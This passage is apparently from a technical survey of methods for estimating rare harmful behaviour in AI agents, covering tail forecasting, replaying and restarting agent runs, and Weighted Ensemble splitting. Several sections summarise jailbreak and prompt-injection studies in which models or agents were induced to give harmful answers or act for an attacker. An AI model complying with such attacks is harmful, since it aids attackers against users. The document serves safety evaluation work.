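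The content platform does something similar. It favours items that a separate model scores as risky, and divides each result by the probability of having picked that item. Over a year, this found between 6 and 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. In simulations, a badly degraded risk score widened the confidence interval by 63% but caused almost no bias. Favouring risky items too strongly widened the interval more. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the risk score made it 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself.

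### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Weighting still requires the analyst to observe some harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict harm that is too rare to appear in the test. Each query has its own probability of producing the behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability (here, q). A query with a q of 1 in 500 can look safe in a single attempt. They measure q for a sample of queries and use the results to estimate the highest q among many more.

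The method converts each q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q. It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line to them:

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line to rarer queries means that −log q shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, 1 task in 100 has a q above 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 has a q above 1%. Then −log q has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst task in 10,000 will have a q of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

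Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on attempts to get chemical and biological weapons information from Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

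In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two assumptions behind the method. First, the line must stay straight well beyond the tested queries, and it does not for several common distributions, including the normal. Second, the test must include the kinds of query that cause the worst failures in use. When they applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

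A good fit to the sample is weak evidence of the tail's shape. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared how quickly extreme toxicity scores become rarer with and without noise added to a model's input. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to change the tail's shape by 0.28 on the standard index, and the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou's larger samples did show light tails of the type that Jones and colleagues assume, but only for toxicity scores and after the scale was transformed.

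A better check is to hold back some of the data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But the held-back set was only about twice as large as the set used to forecast, and deployment may be thousands of times larger than any test. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study changes in the mix of queries.

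For agents, measuring q is the harder problem. Jones and colleagues could often compute the probability of one specific harmful output directly from the model. An agent can cause harm in countless ways, so the analyst has to run each task repeatedly. A hundred runs on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $660,000 at $6.60 a run, and tasks with a q below 1 in 1,000 would usually produce no harmful runs. The line can't be fitted unless at least ten tasks produce harm often enough to measure. The test can also miss rare kinds of task. If only 1 task in 100,000 gives the agent access to a live database, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly contain none, and the fitted line will describe only the risk of the other tasks.

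## Restart the agent from saved points in a run

Plain sampling starts every run from the beginning and records only how it ends. To find where the danger arises, an analyst can rebuild the agent's situation after a chosen step of a recorded run and let the agent continue from there many times. The share of continuations that end in harm estimates g, the probability of harm from that prefix. This works like a dynamic event tree, except that sampling from the model creates the branches, so nobody has to list them.

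### Rebuilding the agent's situation

The record of a run already contains the text part of the agent's state, but the analyst has to reconstruct the files and databases.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix works. For each recorded run, their program starts a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and re-executes the recorded commands in order. After each command, it compares the output, changed files, return code and state of the code repository with those in the recording. Twenty-six rules mask values that vary harmlessly, such as timestamps and temporary file names. If anything else differs, the program rejects the run.

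The program saves an image of the container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To restart from a saved point, it starts a container from the image, gives the agent only the recorded messages up to that step, and lets it continue with a new random seed and the rest of its step budget. To restart from a step between two saved points, it starts from the earlier image and replays the commands in between.

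As a check, Shen and colleagues continued five runs from an empty history and compared the pass rates with those of ordinary runs. No pass rate differed significantly, but with eight continuations per run, the check could detect only large differences.

### The prefix value

The quantity that Shen and colleagues estimate at each step is the prefix value:

V(t) = P(agent solves the task | first t steps of the run, remaining budget)

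Before the first step, V(0) is the task's pass rate, the share of ordinary runs that succeed. At the end of a failed run, V is zero. The loss at one step is the drop:

drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

When the analyst adds up the drops, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. For a failed run of T steps,

sum of drops = V(0) − V(T) = pass rate

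If an agent normally solves a task 60% of the time, the drops in its chance of success along any failed run sum to 0.6, and dividing each drop by 0.6 gives that step's share of the loss. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative drop, so the other drops must sum to more than 0.6. These values apply only to one agent with one budget. A wrong turn that ruins a weak agent's run may barely lower a stronger agent's chances, because the stronger agent usually recovers.

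### Bisection

The main agent in the study was mini-swe-agent, a small open-source program, running the model Qwen3.6-27B with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks eight times each and solved 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. A failed run is informative only if the agent had a real chance of success, so Shen and colleagues took failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes. This left 47 runs that they could replay.

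The median length of these runs was 75 steps. Estimating V from 32 continuations at every step of a run that long would take 2,400 continuations, so Shen and colleagues concentrated the continuations on steps where V seemed to fall.

| Stage | Continuations | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 from every saved point | 111 |
| Bisection | 8 from the midpoint wherever V falls by 0.25 or more between neighbouring saved points | 35 |
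| Confirmation | Up to 32 on each side of the largest drop | 72 |
| Point of no return | 24 from the earliest point after which success is very unlikely | 58 |
| Judges' answers | At least 16 before and after each step that a judge marked | 55 |
| Total | | 331 |

Suppose V is 0.6 at step 10 and 0.2 at step 15. The program estimates V at step 12, moves to the half with the larger drop, and repeats until the drop lies between two consecutive steps. It searches at most three pairs of saved points this way in each run.

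With eight continuations per estimate and V near 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so chance alone will often trigger a search. Running 32 continuations at both ends halves this error. Even so, when Shen and colleagues simulated their whole procedure on the measured curves, it identified the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Skipping confirmation roughly halved the compute and reduced the exact matches to 16%. An analyst can use the procedure to find the part of a run that matters but shouldn't trust the exact step number.

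If a continuation takes 30 steps on average, 331 continuations take about 9,900 steps. At $0.11 a step, the cost in developers' coding sessions, that comes to roughly $1,100 per run.

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell gradually. The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code.

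A step that makes a run fail can look ordinary. In one run on a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, 9 of 32 continuations from the point after step 5 solved the task. At step 6, the agent decided that the fault lay in a different part of the code and ran a harmless file search there. None of the 32 continuations from the point after step 6 succeeded.

### Judges and transcripts

A language model can look for such steps by reading the transcript and marking the first mistake, which takes less compute than restarting the agent. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four OpenAI models, and only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step, the one with the largest drop. For the Matplotlib run, three of the models marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth marked step 49, a test that passed.

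The measured decisive step is uncertain, so even a perfect judge would miss it fairly often. Continuing the run from either side of each step the judges marked gives better evidence. Shen and colleagues tested 95 different marked steps this way. V did not fall at 64 of them, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. With 16 continuations on each side, the test can miss a small real drop but would usually detect a large one.

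The judges still did better than guessing. The best captured 16% of a run's loss within one step of the step it chose, compared with 4% for a random step. But the two newest judges marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human engineer who labelled 30 failed runs marked a step in 23 of them, and only two of those steps matched the measured drop. The pattern held for a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, with 14 correct answers out of 240.

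Models are better at proposing repairs. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), 13 models read 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, and each chose one step and one replacement action per run. A program restored the state before that step, executed the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over a placebo in which the agent repeated its own action. But the step where a correction helps may not be where the agent lost its chance of success, since a later action can often undo an earlier error.

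A judge's answer is therefore a suggestion about where to restart, and the analyst has to test it with continuations. The suggestion may not save much work. When Shen and colleagues simulated a search that first tried the step the best-known judge picked, it needed 255 continuations instead of 276 and was no more accurate.

### Placing branch points for harm

An analyst can use these measurements to decide where a tree should split, instead of following a fixed rule such as splitting at every token or tool call. The step number won't carry over to other runs. In three failed runs of the same Django task, the largest drop came in the first five steps of one run, at step 6 or 7 of another, and at step 13 of the third. The kind of decision, such as choosing which part of the code to investigate, may carry over.

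For harm, g replaces V. On a harmful run, g rises from p to 1, so its rises sum to 1 − p. When p is tiny, this sum hides the early steps. Take the invented agent that tidies up a test database and reaches the live one by mistake:

| Point in the run | g | Increase in g | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.03% | | |
| Connects to the live database | 1.5% | 1.47 points | 50 |
| Issues a delete command | 10% | 8.5 points | 6.7 |
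| Reviewer wrongly approves it | 100% | 90 points | 10 |

In absolute terms, the risk rises most at the end of the run, when it is almost too late to act, but the wrong connection multiplies the risk by 50. When harm is rare, the ratio by which the risk increases is a better guide to where to branch than the absolute increase.

Restarting also reduces the number of runs needed to study the later steps. Estimating g to within 30% takes about 37,000 runs from the start of the task but only about 730 continuations from a point after the wrong connection. The analyst still needs the probability of reaching that point, 2% here, to calculate p, which is 2% × 1.5%. Different runs may reach the live database in different circumstances, so the 1.5% should be an average over many prefixes that reach it.

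It takes more continuations to observe a rarer action. As *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) points out, the chance of seeing an action among a given number of continuations from one prefix depends only on its probability there. Twelve continuations will include an action with a probability of 20% about 93% of the time, but one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 only about 1% of the time.

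Published measurements so far concern common outcomes. The one that comes closest to measuring harm is *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated services such as banking and travel booking. Jia and colleagues replayed about 520 runs to the step where the agent first read the hidden instruction, then sampled the rest of each run four to eight times. They counted a run as harmful if the agent took an action for the attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

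To find out how much the outcome depended on events before that step, they split its variance:

share fixed at reading = variance of g between prefixes / [h × (1 − h)]

Here h is the overall share of harmful runs. The result is 1 if each prefix always or never leads to harm, and 0 if all prefixes are equally risky. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. So without reasoning, the tree should split over what the agent reads, and extra continuations after that point add little. With reasoning, more of the outcome depends on the text the model writes before acting. On the banking tasks where the outcome was still uncertain, the first 30% of that text explained 36% of the remaining variance, and the first 70% explained 62%.

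These results vary between models, so the analyst has to measure each agent separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a share of only 0.52 without reasoning. The attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded in 32% to 42% of runs, so a few continuations were enough.

### What the environment must record

Shen and colleagues could replay 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%), and 72% of those they tried with the second agent. Nearly all the failures came from differences in printed output, often because Python scripts and tests printed random values.

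Discarding such runs can bias an estimate, because they may not be typical. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed their checks, including all 41 with at most one login but only 1 of the 30 with more. Every replay that used several applications failed the checks. When Liu and Lu reset the random seed before each interaction, 68 of the 71 passed. Most of the original mismatches were harmless differences in text about when a login expires, and 66 runs ended with the right database and test result even without the reset.

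An analyst can avoid many of these problems by saving an image while the original run is in progress, since the image then contains whatever the commands actually produced. The record needs more than files, however:

- **Messages and limits.** The restart record in *SERO* (2026), a training method for agents, includes the task, the earlier actions, the agent's history and its remaining budget. If the rebuilt prompt differs from the original, the program marks the branch invalid. The analyst also needs the same model version and sampling settings.
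- **Running programs.** An ordinary container image leaves out the memory of running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving agents' environments, warns that restoring files alone leaves them out of step with that memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) therefore rebuilds an environment only if each action runs as a fresh process, all lasting changes are in designated folders, and no later action needs a background server.
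- **Leftovers from earlier work.** In *AndroidFlux* (2026), which tests phone agents, replaying the actions reproduced 65 of 80 error states. The other 15 needed a saved snapshot, mainly because earlier tasks had changed things such as the order of recently used apps.
- **Random numbers.** The environment can have its own source of chance, such as a tool that fails occasionally, and the record must include how far through its random sequence it has got.

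Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that a test can easily miss an omission of this last kind. They restored five copies of each of 24 saved states from a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Restoring the position in the random sequence removed every difference. A replay check should therefore compare the copies with the original run, not only with each other.

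After the replay, each continuation should get new random numbers for both the model and the environment. Otherwise a tool failure in one continuation will tend to happen in all of them, and the continuations will vary too little.

Two states can differ even when their outputs and databases match. In one AppWorld run, Liu and Lu rebuilt the final state in two ways, and both versions passed every check. They then ran the same short program in each version. The program logged out and tried to edit a playlist with an earlier login. One version allowed the edit and the other refused it, because the two held different login credentials in memory. An agent that continued from these states could reach different endings because of a difference the checks had missed.

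### Services and people outside the test

Replay works only for things the analyst controls. The analyst cannot return a bank, a public website or a colleague's inbox to its state at step 30. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), which deals with cloud programs that call outside services, describes the usual substitute, a second operation that reverses the effect of the first, such as a refund. This only roughly restores the original situation, and it cannot unsend an e-mail. Re-executing recorded commands against live services would be worse, because it could repeat a payment or resend a message.

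Restart support is also uncommon in existing agent software. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services should let each agent work on a lightweight private copy, but owners would have to rebuild their services to support this.

Up to the restart point, a program can return a service's recorded reply, provided the agent's request is the same as in the original run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes that match a condition of valid replay. After the restart point, the agent may send a request that has no recorded reply. The continuation then needs a simulated service or person that can answer anything the agent asks, and the estimate of g will be only as good as those answers. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by simulating the whole business, including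 its refunds and e-mails, so their program could restore every part of it.

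## Copy promising runs and divide their weight

Restarting an agent from a saved point shows how dangerous that point is, but not how often the agent reaches it. Splitting measures both together. The analyst starts many runs, pauses them partway, copies the ones that seem closer to harm, removes some of the others and lets the rest continue. Each run has a weight, the share of the total probability it represents, and the weights sum to one after every pause. The runs form a tree, as in a reactor analysis, but its branches are random and it keeps all of the probability.

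### A toy case with 100 runs

Suppose 100 runs start with a weight of 0.01 each. Halfway through, 10 of them have reached a warning state, such as a connection to a live database. The analyst replaces each of these 10 runs with 10 copies that have a weight of 0.001 each, so the 100 copies together still hold 0.1 of the probability. The other 90 runs hold 0.9. The analyst thins them by keeping 9 at random and giving each a weight of 0.1. The total weight is still 100 × 0.001 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.

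All 109 runs then continue to the end, and the estimate of p is the total weight of the harmful ones. If harm follows the warning state 1% of the time and never happens otherwise, p is 0.1%. A hundred ordinary runs would include a harmful one only about 10% of the time, because about ten of them would reach the warning state. The 100 copies include at least one harmful run 63% of the time, and each harmful copy adds 0.001 to the estimate.

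A probability cutoff of 0.005 would stop all 100 copies because their weights are so small, and the 0.1 of probability that contains all the harm would become truncated probability. Thinning also ends runs, 81 of them here, but the nine survivors take over their weight, so the truncated probability stays at zero. Thinning does add random error, because each survivor now carries the weight of ten runs. If one of them ended in harm after all, it would add 0.1 to the estimate, a hundred times p.

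### The Weighted Ensemble algorithm

Weighted Ensemble is a form of splitting that Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text generation. Their program keeps a fixed number N of partial responses, each with a starting weight of 1/N, and performs four operations at every checkpoint:

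1. **Extend.** The unchanged model continues every response to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. **Group.** The program sorts the responses into groups by a progress score, a number or grouping that indicates how likely each one is to end in harm.
3. **Resample.** Every occupied group gets about the same number of places. The program fills each place by drawing a response from the group, with probability proportional to its weight, and it can draw the same response several times.
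4. **Reweight.** The places in a group share the group's total weight equally.

With 1,000 responses and ten occupied groups, each group is allotted 100 responses. A group of 3 responses with a total weight of 0.003 grows to 100 copies with a weight of 0.00003 each, and a group of 800 responses with a total weight of 0.8 shrinks to 100 responses with a weight of 0.008 each. After the last checkpoint, the program lets every response finish and adds up the weights of the harmful ones.

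Liu and colleagues generate responses of a fixed length, but agents finish at different times. Once a run has ended, its outcome is certain, so the analyst can record its weight and give its place to a run still in progress.

### Why the grouping cannot bias the estimate

Recall that g is the probability of harm from a given prefix. Nobody knows its value, but the proof needs only the following sum:

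S = sum over runs of weight × g(prefix)

At the start, every prefix is empty, so g equals p for each run and S equals p. At the end, g is 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one, so S is the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average if neither extending nor resampling changes S on average.

Extending leaves it unchanged because the g of a prefix is, by definition, the average of g over its possible continuations.

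For resampling, take a group of two runs with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 whose g is 0.1 and 0.5. They contribute 0.003 + 0.005 = 0.008 to S. If the group gets a single place, the program keeps the first run with probability 75% and the second with probability 25%, and the survivor has a weight of 0.04. The average contribution is 0.75 × 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.04 × 0.5, which is again 0.008. In general, for a group with total weight W and n places, the average is

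n × (W / n) × sum over runs of (weight / W) × g = sum over runs of weight × g

Both n and W cancel, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs and any grouping, including groups the analyst chooses after looking at the runs so far. The proof by Liu and colleagues requires only that every continuation comes from the original process. For an agent, that process includes the environment, so the proof would not apply if a copy had the wrong files or login.

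Merging two unlike histories into one state of a Markov chain gives a wrong value of p that more runs will not correct, but putting them into one group only makes the estimate noisier, and it stays correct on average. A graph too coarse to give p can therefore still be useful as a progress score.

### What the grouping does affect

An estimate can be right on average and still be nearly useless in any single use. Resampling a group adds this amount to the variance of the estimate:

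(W² / n) × variance of g within the group

The variance within the group is zero if all its prefixes are equally likely to lead to harm, whether that probability is high or low. A good progress score therefore only has to group prefixes with similar probabilities of harm, and doesn't need to predict those probabilities. If it groups a few dangerous prefixes with many harmless ones, resampling will usually delete the dangerous ones and occasionally give one of them a large weight.

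Extending a run also adds variance, in proportion to the square of the run's weight and to how much g may change before the next checkpoint. The worst case is a run with a large weight at a point where g could change a lot.

Liu and colleagues also derive the gain over plain sampling, which is the number of plain samples that one Weighted Ensemble sample is worth. For large N, the gain is p(1 − p)/σ², where σ² is N times the variance of the estimate. The gain can be below 1, in which case splitting does worse than plain sampling.

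### Tests on generated text

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used a small model that writes children's stories, with a prompt about a girl who finds a huge cabinet in the living room. The rare event was a continuation that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. They generated 1,048,576 ordinary stories to get a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000, then gave each method 14,336 samples in each of 40 trials.

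The first row of the table shows what plain sampling should achieve with 14,336 samples, calculated from the reference. In the last three rows, the program groups stories by the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers the model computes while reading and writing text. A clustering algorithm puts stories with similar numbers together. From the eighth checkpoint on, the program groups stories by toxicity score instead.

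| Grouping | Average estimate | Standard deviation between trials | Trials that returned zero | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling, calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 2.02 |
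| Layer 4, average over tokens | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |

With random groups, 91% of trials returned zero, and the rest averaged about 2.4 in 10,000, roughly 20 times the reference. The method is unbiased, but its individual estimates were almost always wrong. It would need more than five times as many samples as plain sampling.

Splitting on the toxicity score alone failed in a more surprising way. Although 97% of the final stories were toxic, the estimate of how often toxic stories occur was less precise than the one from plain sampling. The classifier judges only the text written so far, and a few opening words reveal little about where the story is going. Early resampling was therefore close to random, and the many toxic stories at the end probably descended from a few lucky prefixes. A thousand descendants of one prefix give a good estimate of the risk from that prefix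 but no information about how often the prefix occurs.

Internal representations did better, presumably because they contain hints about the rest of the story before the text does. But the best gain was only about 2, and it is uncertain because the sample variance over 40 trials is a rough measure when a few large estimates dominate it. Liu and colleagues also tried many layers and switching points, and the three in the table range from no gain to a doubling. An analyst studying a harm too rare to measure would have trouble choosing a layer. If a gain of 2.16 carried over to an agent with a p of 1 in 100,000, reaching a 10% error would take 4.6 million runs instead of ten million, which at $6.60 a run is still about $31 million.

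The average estimates are weak evidence about accuracy. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is 28%, and a 4% difference from it could easily be chance.

Samples from splitting can also be reused when the definition of harm changes. On a different story prompt, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. The reference value for the lower threshold was 2.89 in 10,000, and Weighted Ensemble with internal representations gave 2.85 to 2.95 in 10,000. Two methods that change the model to produce the original event more often gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had rarely sampled the stories that the wider definition added.

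### Jailbreaks of an 8-billion-parameter model

Liu and colleagues also tested two larger models with safety training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on StrongREJECT. This is a set of harmful requests with an automatic evaluator. Each trial used 1,024 samples, and the reference came from 10,000 ordinary responses. The table gives their results for Llama over five trials. The last column is the standard deviation that plain sampling would have with 1,024 samples, calculated from the reference.

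| Type of request | Reference | Internal representations, then harm score | Harm score only | Plain sampling, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 1.77% ± 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 2.06% ± 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.40% ± 0.15 | 0.16 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations between trials, as in the story test, splitting did not beat plain sampling on disinformation or on hate and harassment. For illegal goods, splitting's standard deviation was less than half that of plain sampling, which would be a gain of about 5. That fits the theory, since splitting helps most when the event is rare, but five trials are too few to establish it, and the reference for this category is based on only 25 harmful responses. All three events are also far more common than the harms an analyst would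 need splitting for.

### Levels of a score instead of points in a run

Weighted Ensemble pauses runs at set times. Adaptive multilevel splitting pauses them at set levels of the progress score s. It writes a rare event, such as a score of at least τ, as a chain of more common ones:

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ last level)

Five levels that each let through 10% of the samples give a probability of 1 in 100,000. The program can set the levels as it runs. It scores its current samples, sets the next level so that a chosen share passes, and replaces the rest with copies of those that passed. The copies are identical at first, so the program moves each one at random while keeping it above the level.

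*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring the probability of a 1-in-100,000 event would take roughly 100,000 samples, with 20,000 per level, compared with ten million for plain sampling. This assumes that following the score really leads to the event.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used this idea to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose one particular next token. It is difficult to make small random changes to a text, because changing one word may have a large effect, so they changed the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. They scored each activation by how far the target token led or trailed the best other token. Their method, GA-AMLS, draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones and raises their scores level by level until the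 target token is the model's top choice.

They tested GA-AMLS on models with one, two and four layers and on tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Earlier methods that search for suitable input texts often found none for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. GA-AMLS rarely had this problem, and its estimates were closer to the truth than those of a rival activation method, QLD, when errors in either direction counted equally. QLD did better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, and a safety analyst may well prefer overestimates.

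Some GA-AMLS estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails for some kinds of input. Some of the activations may also not correspond to any text. Weighted Ensemble avoids both problems because it uses the real process instead of a model of it. Parulekar and Liu state that their benchmark does not capture failures that develop over several steps.

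If the analyst copies a run in progress, the agent's own sampling will make the copies diverge, so nothing artificial is needed to separate them. This works only if enough randomness remains in the run, because copies of an agent that almost always makes the same choice will mostly repeat each other.

### The ruler in SCARCE

SCARCE builds on classical subset simulation, an engineering method that needs an expert to write a function measuring how close a case is to failure. Wang and colleagues replace that function with a "ruler", a formula that scores an example by its position relative to labelled examples of success and failure in a model's internal representations.

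In their language-model test, an attacking model tried to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B into giving harmful answers over up to 20 turns, and Llama-Guard-3-8B judged the answers. The rulers used the judge's internal representations of finished answers. Attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, and Wang and colleagues made the event rare by assuming that only 0.1% to 10% of users are attackers.

The ruler that measured distance from the cluster of harmful answers had been among the best on images of handwritten digits, but on jailbreaks its estimates were off by 56.6% on average. A ruler that used only the direction in which the representations vary most was off by 2.6%. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the second ruler's true error could be larger than 2.6%, but the gap between the two rulers is about twice this uncertainty.

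Even the better ruler doesn't pick out exactly the harmful answers, so Wang and colleagues correct its result:

P(harm) = P(score above threshold) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score high. Both are measured on labelled data. When the score was applied to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, and a new one gave 2.93%. An analyst studying a new kind of harm therefore needs labelled examples of it, which are hard to get when the harm is rare. Weighted Ensemble doesn't need this correction, because it counts actual harmful endings and uses the score only to allocate effort.

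SCARCE also guarantees that, under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that its estimate is ever 20 or more times the true value. But an analyst who wants to show that an agent is safe needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and SCARCE doesn't provide one.

### A progress score for an agent

The invented agent that tidies up a test database shows how a good score helps. It has a 2% chance of reaching the live database and, if it does, a 1.5% chance of causing harm. A program can check which database the agent is connected to, so the score can be a simple yes or no. Suppose 1,000 runs have connected to a database, 20 of them to the live one. The analyst copies the 20 to make 500 runs, thins the other 980 to 500, and lets all 1,000 continue.

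On average, about 7.5 of the 500 copies will end in harm, and the relative error of p is about 43%. The same number of ordinary runs would produce at least one harmful ending about a quarter of the time, with a relative error of 183%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 times as many runs to match the relative error of splitting.

More copies would improve this only up to a point, because the estimate of how often the agent reaches the live database still rests on 20 arrivals, which alone leaves an error of 22%. To reduce that error, the analyst has to start more runs or find an earlier sign of danger, such as the agent opening a settings file that contains the database's address.

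Scores can come from several places:

- Facts about the environment, such as the connection above, are cheap to check and hard to misread. The safety questions that experts write for ProbGuard could serve the same purpose.
- A chain fitted to recorded runs assigns a g to every state. The numbers may be wrong, but grouping by them does no harm beyond wasted runs.
- A language model can read the prefix and rate its danger. Judges did poorly at finding decisive steps in the study by Shen and colleagues, so an analyst should expect noisy groups.
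- Internal representations require access to the model's weights. For models that only an API exposes, Liu and colleagues suggest the harm score or a separate text-embedding model, and leave the design of such scores to future work.

A single pass gives no reliable error bar, whatever the score, because the runs share ancestors. The standard formula for independent runs doesn't apply, and neither does the 3/N bound when no run ends in harm. The analyst can instead repeat the whole procedure with fresh starts, for example 20 times with 500 runs each, and estimate the error from how much the results vary. A trial on a more common event, such as any delete command on the live database, can show whether a score helps. If the results vary more between repetitions than they would with plain sampling, the score is making the estimate less precise.

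### Harm in one abrupt step

A progress score works only if danger builds up in detectable stages. In the toy case, the 100 copies gave a gain of about 8.5 over plain sampling because harm never came without the warning. If 1 in 10,000 runs with no warning also ended in harm, those runs would supply only 8% of all harm, but the gain would fall to about 1.1. The nine no-warning runs left after thinning have a weight of 0.1 each, so the estimate would usually miss their harm but on rare occasions jump to about a hundred times p.

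Less thinning would have helped. Sharing the 109 places almost equally, with 57 for the warned runs and 52 for the others, gives a gain of about 3. This split follows from the square-root rule for dividing runs among tasks. But the rule needs each group's probability of harm, which the analyst doesn't know for the runs that look safe. Guessing too low is a serious mistake, so it is safer to keep a large share of the places for runs without any warning.

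If all harm is abrupt, no score can help. For example, if an agent has the same tiny chance of issuing a disastrous command at every step, whatever it did before, then every simulated step is equally likely to produce the harm, whichever copy takes it, and resampling only adds noise.

Copying helps more when the analyst knows when the abrupt step occurs. Suppose the only dangerous moment is a clean-up at step 50 of 60. Ten copies made after step 49 take 49 + 10 × 11 = 159 steps, whereas ten full runs take 600, so the same number of steps gives almost four times as many clean-ups. But these clean-ups follow fewer distinct prefixes, which matters if the earlier steps influence what the agent does at step 50.

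Many agents will have harms of both kinds. In the database example, copying runs again when the agent issues a delete command would make the estimate of the risk that passes through the human reviewer more precise. The maintenance script gives no further warning, so the estimate of its risk depends entirely on the copies made at the connection.

### Splitting agents that use tools

In the three tests of rare probabilities described above, Liu and colleagues generate text from a fixed prompt, Parulekar and Liu study a single token, and Wang and colleagues score finished answers. None of the models calls a tool or changes an environment, so none of the tests covers a working agent.

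*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) copies and prunes partial runs of agents that act in steps, but to improve the agents rather than to estimate a probability of harm. The agents shop on a simulated website, carry out simulated science experiments and follow crafting recipes in a text game. At chosen steps in several parallel runs, a separately trained model predicts each run's future reward, and the program copies the promising runs and drops others. The method beat ordinary prompting in all three environments. With enough parallel runs, it also beat agents trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning. It needs to sample from the agent but doesn't need access to its weights.

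An analyst could reuse most of this method to estimate harm, but would have to treat the weights differently. After each round of copying, Hwang and colleagues reset all weights to the same value. The surviving runs then represent an agent that earns more reward than the original, so the fraction of them with some outcome is no longer the original agent's probability of that outcome. To estimate p, the program would have to divide each run's old weight among its copies, as Weighted Ensemble does.

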